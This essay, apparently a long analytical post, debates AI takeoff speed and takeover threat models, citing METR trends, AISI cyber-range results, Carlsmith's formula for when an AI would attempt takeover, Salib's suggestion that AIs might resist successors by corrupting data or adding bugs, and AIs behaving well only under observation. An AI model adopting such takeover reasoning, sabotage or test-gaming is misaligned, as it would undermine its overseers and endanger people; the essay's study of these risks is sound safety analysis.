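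In a comment on *Foom & Doom 1*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt suggests that the first versions of a new algorithm would probably be very inefficient. To match top experts, they might need 1,000 times as much computing power as a human brain uses in a lifetime, and improving them would take time. He expects that more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU, someone will use a much bigger cluster to train a system that automates large parts of AI research.

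Greenblatt also estimates that AlphaGo Zero's method needs 30 to 300 times as much computing power to produce a player far better than any human as it needs to match a skilled human. During one training run, the program went from about the level of the thousandth-best human to somewhat above the best in 25 hours, but he warns that progress within a single run can look misleadingly fast.

Whether a 300-fold increase in training computation would delay superhuman AI depends on how much the first human-level version needs. If it needs 2 × 10^22 operations, as Byrnes guesses, the superhuman version would need 6 × 10^24, about 1% of Grok 4's training run, so any large AI company could train it at once. If the first version is 1,000 times less efficient than that, it would need 2 × 10^25 operations and the superhuman version 6 × 10^27. That is 12 times Grok 4's run, and training runs would take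 about a year and a half to grow that much at the recent rate of fivefold a year.

Greenblatt and Byrnes therefore differ mainly over how efficient the first impressive version would be. New technology usually starts out inefficient, which favours Greenblatt. But in his scenario, AI does much of the AI research before superintelligence arrives, so if he is right, a self-improvement loop would probably have started by then.

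Another commenter argues that because natural selection works by small steps, each of which has to be useful, the brain's algorithm probably contains many separate innovations, perhaps 20. If so, AI researchers might find several of them, build something impressive, and then need years to find the rest. Someone else replies that inventors developed the modern steam engine gradually from cruder machines, but a person copying one piece by piece might see nothing work until the last piece was in place. Byrnes replies that a system with only some of the innovations would be no better than existing language models, so nobody would be impressed by it.

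Greenblatt thinks developers would combine the new method with language models, or at least with imitation of human data, and get useful results sooner. Byrnes doubts that imitation would help. He compares language models to the Go programs that came before AlphaGo, which were decent players and belonged to a different line of development. Greenblatt points out that if the analogy holds, language models could do a large share of human work before the new algorithm overtook them. A superintelligence would then arrive in a world already full of capable AI, whereas Byrnes pictures a world much like the present one.

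The history of technology gives some idea of how often jumps happen. AI Impacts examined 37 technological trends and reported in 2020 that ten events had each produced more than a century's worth of progress at the earlier rate. The most famous was the atomic bomb, which increased explosive power per kilogram by an amount that would otherwise have taken thousands of years. AI Impacts chose many of the trends because someone suspected they contained a jump, so jumps should be less common in ordinary technologies.

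The atomic bomb partly fits Byrnes's argument because it came from a new physical principle rather than better chemical explosives. It shows that large jumps happen. But the United States needed more than 100,000 workers to build it, so the best example of a large jump doesn't support the idea that such jumps take few resources.

### The steady trend among language models

If training alone could suddenly produce a far more capable AI, models from the past few years might show signs of it. METR's best-known measure is the *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time. Most of the tasks involve software. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in November 2026 that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. It had been about an hour in March 2025, and the best public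 models had since reached 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks.

Progress has accelerated, but without an obvious leap. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. The November 2026 figure is about 110 days. Greenblatt had thought that a large increase in reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding success, might bring very fast progress in 2025. Developers made that increase, and several also trained models much larger than GPT-4, but he saw no very large jumps.

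An early-2026 post, *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, predicted that the faster pace would slow down again in 2026 or 2027. It had not slowed by November, when time horizons were still doubling every 3.6 months, which is a tenfold increase each year.

The trend has been regular enough to forecast. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, whose estimates Karnofsky used, predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) explains that this seemed much too low by March, because a new model had raised the horizon from about five hours to about 12 in two and a half months. METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to her original prediction, though the two are based on different sets of tasks.

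METR's chart cannot rule out smaller jumps. The 95% confidence interval for the model that surprised Cotra ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. At the current pace, that range covers about 13 months of progress, so a model could be half a year ahead of the trend and no one could tell from its score.

The growth rate of AI time horizons is better established than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons could all be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3 if the human times were consistently overestimated or underestimated.

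The same multiple on the chart can also reflect different gains in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) uses results from 26 AIs on 228 tasks to estimate how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time people need to do it. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A small improvement in a model could therefore look large on one part of the chart and barely show up on another.

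This record makes it less likely that the next language model will suddenly be superhuman at everything. Byrnes, however, expects language models to improve steadily until something else overtakes them. The record is much weaker evidence against his view, because measurements of language models can't show how the first brain-like AI would behave.

### From never to always in one generation

Results in computer security look much less smooth. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, builds simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, for AI models to attack. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes its hardest range yet, which has strong security controls and no planted weaknesses. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests*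 (2026) reports 11 completed runs for GPT-6 Astra and 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Even so, the success rate rose from zero to 100% in one generation, which looks like the kind of jump that the METR trend lacks.

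It may be much less of a jump than it looks. An attack on a network is a long chain of steps, and a model that fails at any of them may get nowhere. If every step has the same chance of success and one failure ends the attempt, the chance of finishing is the chance per step multiplied by itself once for each step:

| Success rate per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | practically 0% |
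| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

If a model's success rate on each step rises from 95% to 99.9%, its chance of completing a 100-step attack rises from about 0.6% to 90%, while its chance of completing a 10-step attack rises only from 60% to 99%.

The same reasoning gives a rough idea of how much better GPT-6.2 Astra must have been than GPT-5.6 Sol. Suppose that Sol also had 12 attempts. For each model's result to have had an even chance, Astra's error rate per step would have to be about 50 times lower than Sol's. If both results were partly luck, and each had only a one-in-ten chance, Astra's error rate would still have to be about nine times lower. The number of steps makes little difference to these ratios.

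A ninefold drop is large for one generation, but a model can achieve it by learning to catch its own mistakes, even if its basic skill at each step stays the same. Suppose each try at a step fails 10% of the time. With only one try per step, the model finishes a 100-step attack about three times in 100,000. If it notices failures and can try each step twice, only 1% of steps fail and it finishes 37% of the time. With three tries, it finishes 90% of the time.

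AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says the range was meant to test whether models could discover an attack path by themselves. GPT-5.6 Sol may instead have lacked one essential ability, such as finding a previously unknown flaw in a particular kind of software. It would then have failed every time, however reliable it was at everything else, and the newer models' success would reflect a real gain in that ability.

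A record of where each attempt failed could help distinguish these explanations. Repeated failures at the same step would suggest a missing skill, while failures scattered along the chain would point to ordinary unreliability. AISI charted models' progress through the main milestones of an attack on an earlier range. It also found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could not finish another range, Cooling Tower, because the model got stuck in the sections made up of ordinary office computers before it reached the industrial machinery. A newer version of the same model, which AISI tested later, completed both ranges.

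Graded tests of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra show something in between. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* used several sets of security challenges, with these results:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Real systems, easy | 14% | 63% |
| Real systems, medium | 15% | 30% |
| Real systems, hard | 17% | 39% |
| Real systems, elite | 0% | 0% |
| Complete attack scenarios | 27% | 59% |

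The success rate roughly doubled on most of these tests. This is rapid progress, but GPT-5.6 Sol was clearly already capable of some hacking, and both models still failed the hardest challenges.

According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that time horizons for security tasks were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then went well beyond the faster trend, though it was unclear whether they had started a new trend or made a single jump. Security ability has certainly accelerated, but the all-or-nothing result on Zero Energy probably makes the change look more sudden than it was.

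### What would count as a real jump

AI Impacts measures a jump by the years of ordinary progress it saves, and this method works for AI too. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, a model that went straight from a 27-hour horizon to a working year of about 2,000 hours would be about 22 months ahead of the trend. That is far outside the uncertainty in METR's measurements and longer than most of the leads that AI companies are likely to have over each other. AI Impacts' threshold for old technologies, a jump of a century, isn't useful here because it would mean more than 300 doublings.

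The score would have to give credit for partial success, because otherwise a small gain in reliability could look like a leap. The leap should also appear in several unrelated fields, since Byrnes's algorithm should be good at anything it has time to learn. A model that leapt ahead only in hacking might have had a lot of extra training in it.

Researchers would also have to compare the new system with the best unreleased one, because METR's trend covers public models. If a company kept two generations to itself and then released a third, the public would see a jump that had not happened inside the company. The jump would still be just as sudden for the company's rivals and for governments.

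The first sign of Byrnes's algorithm might be how few resources it needs. Suppose a small team trained a system from scratch on ten chips, with no human text to imitate, and it did useful intellectual work that the largest language models could not. That would be strong evidence for his view, whatever the system's time horizon. If he is right about the rest, people would then have at most two years before superintelligence. If Greenblatt is right, they would first see a clumsier version that needs more resources, running in a large data centre where governments and other companies would be more likely to notice it.

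## Which would come first: the ability to take over or the ability to improve AI

Byrnes thinks an AI good enough at research to improve itself could already take over. Bostrom expects an AI to improve itself first and become able to take over as a result.

Krakovna (2015), in *Risks From General Artificial Intelligence Without an Intelligence Explosion*, wrote that she would expect general AI to threaten humanity's survival even if she knew an intelligence explosion was impossible. She thought an explosion was fairly likely, but she objected to sceptics who found it far-fetched and concluded that there was nothing to worry about.

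Five of Krakovna's six reasons are about why an AI would have dangerous goals or be hard to contain. The other is that companies and governments want the most powerful AI they can get, so they will keep improving it until they hit physical limits, which are probably above human level in many respects. People could therefore build a superhuman AI themselves, one model after another. Krakovna argues that governments are slow and might not keep up even if this took years, though some expect that it would leave enough time to stay in control.

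*Existential risk from AI without an intelligence explosion* (Mennen, 2017) compares two thresholds. An intelligence explosion starts when AI is sufficiently better than human researchers at making AI. An AI gains a decisive strategic advantage when it is sufficiently better than humanity at shaping the world to fit its goals. If AI crosses the research threshold first, an explosion starts and the decisive advantage soon follows, but if it crosses the other threshold first, it can take over without an explosion.

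Mennen argues that either ability could come first. Some tasks that are hard for people are easy for AI, and vice versa, so AI research could be one of the last things AI masters. Before then, an AI that was only moderately superhuman in a few areas might take over by exploiting a weakness no person would have thought of, or it might be good enough at another kind of engineering to build machines that outcompete people.

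He offered this only as a plausibility argument, and part of it looks weaker now. In 2017 AI could barely help to program AI, so it was reasonable to guess that this would stay hard. But by late 2026, according to METR, AI had roughly doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic.

There are also two general reasons to expect research ability first. One is that an AI has to outdo only the people who work on AI to cross the research threshold, at most tens of thousands by the estimate in *Counting AGIs*, but has to overcome everyone to take over. The other is that developers help AI do research by giving it chips, training it and correcting its mistakes, whereas an AI planning a takeover has to work in secret and against resistance.

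On the other hand, an AI might need to beat humanity at only one weak point to take over, just as a burglar doesn't have to be stronger than the whole police force to rob a house.

### What sets the takeover threshold

In *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)*, Sotala asks which skills an AI would need for a takeover, and how good it would have to be at each. Success depends on whether some method of attack beats the defence against it, so a small edge in one important skill might be enough. He thinks people concentrate on fast takeoffs because an AI vastly better than us at everything would obviously have whatever skills it needs.

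In Sotala's example, an AI is very good at biological warfare and moderately good at logistics and production. It releases plagues that wreck human society, then uses legally bought drone factories to build its own infrastructure and occupy what people have abandoned. Sotala cites the security expert Bruce Schneier's idea that attackers tend to adopt new technology before defenders do. Schneier also says that society usually wins anyway, because attackers can't do enough damage to destroy it. That record is only partly reassuring about AI, since most human attackers depended on society.

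In his later post, Sotala calls the skills that matter "crucial capabilities" and lists biological warfare, cyberwarfare and social manipulation. The level an AI needs in each depends on how well people have prepared, so better vaccines or more secure software would raise the threshold. People could also lower it without noticing. For example, if a company's AI adviser has never been wrong and no manager wants to risk their job by overruling it, the AI runs the company without having become any more capable. An attacker in some positions needs no special ability, since whoever controls a nuclear power's arsenal could start a world war.

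The threshold also depends on what the AI wants. An AI that only wants to calculate digits of pi can use any method, including killing everyone. One that wants people alive today to be happy has to take over without hurting many of them, which is harder.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that the classic arguments of Bostrom and Yudkowsky assume that takeover is very easy, with many routes open to the AI and success almost certain. Bostrom, for instance, imagines an AI that has to make a single paperclip and takes over the world to make sure it has made one. This makes sense only if taking over has almost no downside for the AI.

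If the AI might fail, it has to compare an attempt with its best peaceful option. Let *S* be the value it places on a successful takeover, *F* the value of a failed one and *B* the value of the peaceful option. An attempt is worthwhile for the AI only if its chance of success, *p*, satisfies

*p* > (*B* − *F*) / (*S* − *F*)

Suppose a successful takeover is worth 100 to the AI and a failed one is worth 0. If continuing to do its job is worth 60, it will attempt a takeover only if its chance of success is above 60%. If its developers are about to replace it, and continuing to do its job is therefore worth only 10, a chance of just over 10% is enough.

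Carlsmith also thinks the number of routes to takeover matters. An AI with many routes can choose one that avoids whatever its training has made it unwilling to do. If its only route involves lying to people, even a fairly crude reluctance to lie might stop it.

An AI's chance of succeeding at a takeover therefore rises gradually from almost nothing to near certainty, and how early it would act depends on its situation. Mennen accepts that an AI that hadn't been through an intelligence explosion would have a smaller advantage over people and so would be more likely to fail. Such an AI might prefer to wait. If waiting would raise its chance from 30% to 90%, it should wait unless it thinks there is more than a two-in-three chance that someone will replace or beat it in the meantime.

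Sotala thinks the risk of another AI taking over first could be serious. If several AIs could each take over after enough preparation, each has a reason to move before the others do. Some might try with very poor odds because they expect their odds to get even worse.

### Whether an AI could do without people

An AI that destroyed civilization while relying on human-run power stations would soon lose power. Sotala concludes that an AI with a destructive plan needs to be able to rebuild afterwards, unless it expects people to destroy it anyway and decides to take the risk.

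Cotra proposed a milestone for this in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, in January 2026. AI is *self-sufficient* if it could keep making copies of itself indefinitely after every human had died. It would need robots to repair its data centres and power supply, and eventually to mine quartz, make chips and build new power stations. She thinks AI will more likely than not reach this milestone within ten years.

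The journalist Timothy B. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median is 50 years, and he thinks there is a 10% to 20% chance that it will never happen. The two debated the question in an interview, *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*

Lee's main argument is that machines spread slowly through the physical world even after they work. Six years earlier, he had seen small delivery robots that seemed ready to be everywhere, but they still aren't. He also thinks robots lack people's skilled hands and durability. Human hands have many touch sensors and can pick up fragile objects. A human body can work for decades, while a prototype robot might run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days.

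Cotra thinks robots' AI has been worse than their hardware. If better AI could make today's robots useful, the question would be how many of them existed.

If factories make 10,000 usable humanoid robots this year and double their output every year, they will have made about 10 million after ten years and 100 million a little over three years later. Cotra thinks AI would need millions of bodies to sustain a civilization of reasonable size, so steady doubling roughly fits her forecast. Lee talks of 100 million to a billion. He also doubts that the doubling has begun, because he doesn't think existing robots are good enough to count. If many robots wear out within weeks, these totals would also greatly overstate how many are still working.

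They also disagree about unwritten knowledge. Lee imagines that everyone in the chip industry disappears but leaves the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan know details such as which settings stop a particular machine from causing a particular fault. Cotra expects companies to train AI on that work because it would be profitable. She also expects AI to get much better at working things out by trial and error.

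Lee seems right that this would take a long time if an AI had to start from nothing. But the AI would have until its existing chips wore out to build a chip factory. If a tenth of the remaining chips failed each year, about 35% would still work after ten years. Electricity is more urgent, although most of the demand for it would end once people were gone.

An AI could also keep people alive to do the work. Cotra guesses that AI currently depends on tens of millions of people, and she would like someone to track that number as it falls. Once it fell to thousands or hundreds, the AI could rely on a small group of willing or coerced people. Lee doubts the number will fall that far, because the jobs are spread across many places. For example, an AI that needs something from a mine in Chile needs someone at that mine.

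He does think AI could direct a society of people wearing cameras and earpieces at least a decade before robots could replace them. He hopes people would refuse, but refusing might be dangerous after a takeover.

Logistics are therefore a strong objection to the idea that AI could soon kill everyone and survive, but a weaker one to the idea that it could soon take control. Cotra herself thinks AI could plausibly hold power securely while still depending on people for physical work.

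Which ability comes first depends partly on whether an AI must be self-sufficient before it can take over. In a later post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra expects AI to automate AI research first, and the improved AI to then learn robotics, mining and chipmaking from much less data than current systems need. If a takeover required self-sufficient AI, research ability would almost certainly come first, and on her forecast self-improvement would produce much of the remaining progress toward self-sufficiency. If an AI could take over while still relying on people to run the world for it, the order is much less certain.

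### Whether a misaligned AI would want a successor

Even if research ability came first, an AI might choose not to use it. Mennen suggested that an AI might refrain from building a more capable one if it couldn't make the new AI share its preferences. An AI with an explicit description of its preferences could largely avoid this problem by copying the description into the new AI, but present-day AI has no such description.

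The law professor Peter Salib argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024) that a stronger AI threatens a weaker AI for the same reasons that it threatens people. In his example, an AI that makes paperclips builds a more powerful AI to collect steel, and the new AI starts to dismantle the hardware that the old one runs on.

Training the old AI and its successor to make paperclips might not give them compatible goals. If each is rewarded only for the clips it makes itself, they are competitors. Training also tends to produce goals that were only correlated with success. The old AI might have learned to value bending wire, while its successor finds that casting clips in moulds is faster and learns to value that. The successor would make more paperclips, but that wouldn't satisfy the old AI, which values bending wire.

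Whether an AI would choose to improve itself depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving AI, recognizing that a better AI might be dangerous to it, and aligning the better AI with its own goals. Salib thinks AI will probably recognize the danger first, since most people can follow the argument but few can advance AI research. Salib expects alignment to come last, because nobody has managed it yet. By the time such an AI could improve itself, it would already understand why it shouldn't. Salib therefore predicts that progress will pause at around human level, "at least if AIs have their way".

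In response to the worry that AI might solve alignment early and then improve itself without stopping, he argues that this is likely only if alignment is easier than improving AI. People can already improve AI, so if alignment is easier, they would probably solve it soon too.

Others expect the opposite. If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?* argues that AIs able to improve themselves probably will, because being smarter helps with almost any goal. Salib would accept this about an AI that could keep its goals intact. Some improvements are also fairly safe for the AI, such as running the same model on faster hardware. Salib admits this is less risky, but thinks a much faster copy might still come to behave differently.

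The bigger difficulty is that developers, not the AI, decide whether to build its successor. If it refuses to help, they can retrain it, do the work themselves or use another model, so one willing model out of ten would be enough. Salib concedes that people might push AI to superhuman levels anyway. He suggests that AIs could resist by corrupting data, adding bugs or producing misleading results, but they would have to do this at every leading company and go undetected for a long time.

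Salib thinks this reluctance should lower our estimates of the risk, but it could also raise them. Suppose a misaligned AI expects its developers to replace it within months with a stronger model that won't share its goals. Its peaceful option is then worth little, so by the formula above it might attempt a takeover even with poor odds. An AI that feared recursive self-improvement would therefore have a reason to act before that process had gone very far.

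### What AI could do by late 2026

In *TasteVal* (2026), Jaffe and Sherburn measured part of what researchers call taste, namely the ability to choose good experiments and draw the right conclusions from them. They wrote eight AI research problems on subjects such as selecting training data. The model being tested can only describe experiments. A second AI, the same one every time, writes the code, runs it on a single H100 GPU and reports the results, so the model can't make up for poor ideas with good programming.

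They also recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each problem, and used the best human attempt as the standard. If the expert needed 20 hours of chip time to reach a certain result and the model needed 10, the model scores 2.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). An attempt cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The best models' scores had doubled every three months since December 2025, and every 14 months before that.

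This weakens the objection that automated researchers would spend most of their time waiting for chips. Halving the chip time a researcher needs to reach a result helps as much as doubling the speed of the chips.

But the tasks are in some ways easier than real frontier research, because they fit on one chip and a program can score them quickly. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the scores of the two models they tested fell by about half, though with so few problems this could be chance. The quality of the models' final results, ignoring how long they took, was doubling only every 14.6 months.

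The models also didn't invent anything. None of the 540 final submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component missing from the existing literature. None of the human submissions did either, so this is weaker evidence about AI than it seems. About 72% of the human submissions combined known methods, 20% tuned a standard recipe and 8% modified a known method.

*TasteVal* gives the model a problem, so it doesn't test whether AI can choose problems worth solving. Other tests suggest that choosing them is harder. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions.

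*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave models the research literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what people published in 2026. The models matched human researchers on broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. However, this test would give a low score to a good idea that no person had thought of. People also disagree about which ideas are good. Anthropic built a test from 92 pairs of safety research proposals and estimated that human researchers agree with the test's preferred answer 77% of the time.

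Physical skill was further behind but also improving quickly. The robotics company XDOF tested models on 16 tasks with two-armed robots, repeating each task 30 times. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra succeeded 19.6% of the time and that GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, succeeded 41.2% of the time. The newer model could tie a knot, and it could also unfold a T-shirt, which no model had managed in 143 earlier attempts.

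Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that the ability of the best robot-control system rose more than ninefold in three months, after rising 2.4-fold in the previous year. Ability here means the odds of beating an older system called π0. Those odds had reached about 104 to 1, which implies that they were below 12 to 1 three months earlier, so the chance of beating π0 rose only from about 92% to 99%. A plainer measure, the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time, rose from 25% to 43%. Playground adds that robots are still slow and that most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

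The two highest-ranked systems in Playground's index are general language models. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes how an OpenAI employee connected GPT-6 Astra to a cheap robot arm and got it to paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. These results support Cotra's view that robots were held back by their AI, since better AI made existing bodies much more useful. They don't address Lee's worries about cost and repairs. For example, a robot's success rate on a folding task doesn't show whether it will still work after a year in a mine.

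The ability to improve AI was probably arriving first. AI was already speeding up AI research considerably, but it was far from able to run its own supply chain. Hacking doesn't require physical work, though, and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into AISI's hardest simulated network, which had no active defenders. If hacking and persuasion were enough for a takeover, the thresholds for the two abilities could be close together.

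### "Not required" does not mean "will not happen"

Suppose AI needs to become four times as capable to reach the research threshold and 16 times as capable to take over. These numbers are invented, and a single scale of ability is a simplification. If human-led research doubles AI's ability every six months, AI reaches the research threshold after 12 months and the takeover threshold after 24.

If AI leads the research from month 12 and makes progress four times as fast, the last two doublings take three months instead of 12, so AI can take over at month 15. Recursive self-improvement makes this ability arrive nine months earlier, but it isn't required, because human-led research would have produced the same ability by month 24.

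If human-led research would instead have stalled when AI was eight times as capable, the loop would have been essential. Research ability comes first in both versions, so we can't tell from the order alone whether a takeover requires self-improvement. That depends on whether people could have made the remaining progress without AI's growing help, and whether it would have taken them two years or fifty.

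Evidence that research ability is arriving first therefore makes it more likely that recursive self-improvement will happen before a takeover. It is much weaker evidence that stopping recursive self-improvement would prevent a takeover. In the example, a complete and permanent ban on AI doing AI research would delay the takeover threshold by nine months. People might use those months well, but AI would still become just as capable of taking over.

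Even if the ability to take over came first, an AI might improve itself before attempting a takeover. An AI with a 30% chance of success would gain a lot by improving itself, provided it could keep its goals. It might also improve itself after taking over, when nobody could interfere.

Mennen's two thresholds could also be close together. Robot control improved when general models improved, which suggests that many abilities improve together. If most of what makes an AI good at research also makes it good at hacking, planning and persuasion, AI might cross both thresholds within a few months, and the order would matter less than either side assumes.

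### Measurements that could settle the order

For AI research, Cotra suggests asking what would happen if the leading AI company fired all its technical staff. She describes three milestones. AI reaches *adequacy* when research would continue without people, even very slowly. It reaches *parity* when removing the AI would slow research more than removing the people would, and *supremacy* when research would go faster without the people. She wouldn't be very surprised if AI had already reached adequacy in AI research, which is hard to detect because no company would hand all its research over to an AI that could barely do it.

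A company could test this on a small scale by giving four similar teams the same research problems for a few months. One team would have only people, one only AI, and one both. The fourth would work with AI models from a year earlier, much as Yudkowsky proposed giving Intel's engineers old computers. If the fourth team fell further behind with each new generation of models, the loop would be getting stronger.

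Nobody can test a takeover directly, but researchers can test the skills it would need separately, against realistic opposition. For instance, AISI could run its cyber ranges with experienced defenders who have their own AI. Researchers should report how far the attacker got compared with what the defenders could stop, and repeat the tests as defences improve. For logistics, Cotra wants a map of everything people still do to keep AI running. It should cover how long robots last between repairs and how many people the system could lose before the data centres failed.

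Research ability would clearly have come first if AI matched human researchers at AI research while defended networks still kept it out and it still depended on millions of cooperative people. Takeover ability would have come first if AI could reliably beat well-prepared defenders and keep its machines running while AI research still stopped without people. Research ability is much easier to measure, because companies can test it in their own labs. Any estimate of how close AI is to taking over will leave out weaknesses that nobody has thought to test.

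## Whether a takeover could be sudden if AI improved gradually

Even if AI improves in small steps, a takeover might be sudden, and people might not see it coming. A dispute about this began in September 2025 over *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone on Earth.

In *More Was Possible*, a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for the magazine Asterisk, Collier objects that Yudkowsky and Soares's case depends on a fast takeoff, which they barely defend. They write that humanity "only gets one shot at the real test" and so can't learn from its mistakes. Collier thinks that if progress is continuous, even if it is fairly fast, people will have more than one chance, because future AI will be similar enough to present AI for work on present AI to be useful. She adds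 that Yudkowsky once expected AI to pass almost instantly from the level of a village idiot to Einstein's, and that real AI has spent plenty of time in between.

Yudkowsky told Collier that his arguments don't depend on a fast takeoff. Max Harms, who works at the same institute as Yudkowsky and Soares, defends this at length in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025). He accepts that Yudkowsky thinks an intelligence explosion is fairly likely, but says that catastrophe is the most likely outcome even if AI improves slowly.

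### The scenario in the book

Yudkowsky and Soares tell a story about an AI called Sable, which a company has just finished training. The engineers leave it to think for sixteen hours overnight, and it forms a plan that conflicts with what they want. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) summarises the rest: Sable escapes the company's control, starts a plague that lasts for years, and eventually covers the Earth with power plants and solar panels.

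According to Harms, Yudkowsky and Soares deliberately wrote a story in which the AI, Sable, can't improve itself much until after humanity has lost. The intelligence explosion and the nanotechnology come later. People made the technical advances that Sable relies on, so Sable would still take over if AI's contribution to research were frozen before the story began.

Clara Collier replied in the comments that her wording had been too strong. She no longer claimed that the argument needs an intelligence explosion, but still thought it needs a "radical discontinuity" between the first dangerous AI and earlier ones. As she reads the story, Sable gains overnight a completely new ability and desire to take over, and safeguards that worked on earlier models suddenly fail.

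Other commenters thought Collier was exaggerating the jump. One pointed out that Sable benefits from three technical advances, and that you could probably find about three of similar importance between GPT-4 and GPT-5. He put the story at around the 80th percentile of strangeness for a world that follows current trends. Another partly agreed with Collier because a single change both makes Sable more capable and defeats its safeguards, which might not happen in a story with more continuous progress.

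Sable could be an ordinary technical improvement over earlier models and still have abilities that shock people. In one generation, OpenAI's models went from never breaking into AISI's hardest simulated network to always doing so, even though the time horizons METR measured that year rose without an obvious leap.

Collier and Harms are also partly arguing about different conclusions. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that everyone will die, and Collier says they haven't shown this. She would agree that the chance of it is unacceptably high, and she calls their case "maybe plausible" without a discontinuity. One plausible story is enough to show that a takeover doesn't *require* self-improvement, so she and Harms hardly disagree on that narrower question.

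### Two meanings of "only one chance"

People who say that humanity has only one chance may mean that the first AI able to take over will surprise us and be so different from earlier systems that experience with them won't help. Or they may mean that failure would be irreversible, no matter when it happened or how familiar the AI was.

Harms means that a takeover would be irreversible. He compares the situation to deflecting a newly discovered asteroid. People already have spacecraft and know a lot that would help, but if the attempt fails, everyone dies and nobody can try again.

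The whole argument goes roughly like this:

1. At some point, AI becomes able to take over if it tries.
2. If that AI is misaligned, it tries and succeeds.
3. People can't undo a successful takeover, so they can't learn from one.
4. Their methods for aligning AI therefore have to work the first time that failure would be fatal.
5. What they have learned from weaker AI won't be enough for this.
6. They will therefore fail.

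The first four steps don't depend on whether the AI arrives next week or after a century of slow progress. Speed matters for the fifth, because fast progress leaves less time to study weaker systems, and a sudden jump could make the lessons from them out of date.

People sometimes get a difficult thing right on their only attempt. The two Apollo 11 astronauts who landed on the Moon would probably have died if their landing craft had failed there. But two months earlier, Apollo 10 had rehearsed almost everything except the landing, flying to within about 15 kilometres of the surface. Collier hopes that gradual AI progress will allow rehearsals like this.

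Harms agrees that a long period with weaker AI would help, but he worries that this practice might be misleading. An AI that clearly can't take over has little reason to consider it, and the first AI that can might also be the first to put much effort into scheming. Another defender of the book imagines a ruler who thinks his general can never stage a coup because the general gets only one new soldier a day. The general's behaviour while his army is small doesn't show what he will do when it is large enough.

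AI might also behave well because it knows people are watching. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, reports Christiano's warning that AI systems can recognise tests and already adjust their behaviour to what they think the evaluator wants. Good behaviour in a test may therefore not show how an AI would behave outside it.

Suppose a new kind of AI has 100 flaws, any of which could lead it to seize control. Ninety show up in weaker versions, and developers fix half of those that remain in each generation. The other ten show up only once the AI could succeed in seizing control.

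| Generations before AI can take over | Visible flaws left | Hidden flaws left |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 23 | 10 |
| 5 | about 3 | 10 |
| 10 | practically 0 | 10 |

More generations of AI get rid of visible flaws, as Collier points out, but not hidden ones, as Harms points out. Gradual progress could be enough to make AI safe if there are no hidden flaws. Otherwise, people would need a way to find the flaws before they cause harm, such as understanding what happens inside the AI.

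Kraus thinks Yudkowsky and Soares don't explain why they expect a sharp divide between AI that is weak enough to study safely and AI that is strong enough to put us past the point of no return. They may be assuming that ability will rise sharply past some threshold. But an AI's behaviour could change suddenly even if its ability grows gradually, because its incentives change once it can take over.

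Collier also doubts that any particular level of intelligence makes an AI able to take over. She thinks there is a huge range of intelligence in which AI would be better than human experts but still unable to defeat humanity alone, and that the outcome in that range would depend on how people and other AIs responded. Biologists have told her that the bioengineering in takeover stories would take many rounds of slow experiments. If she is right, some AIs might try to take over and fail, and people could learn a lot from those failures.

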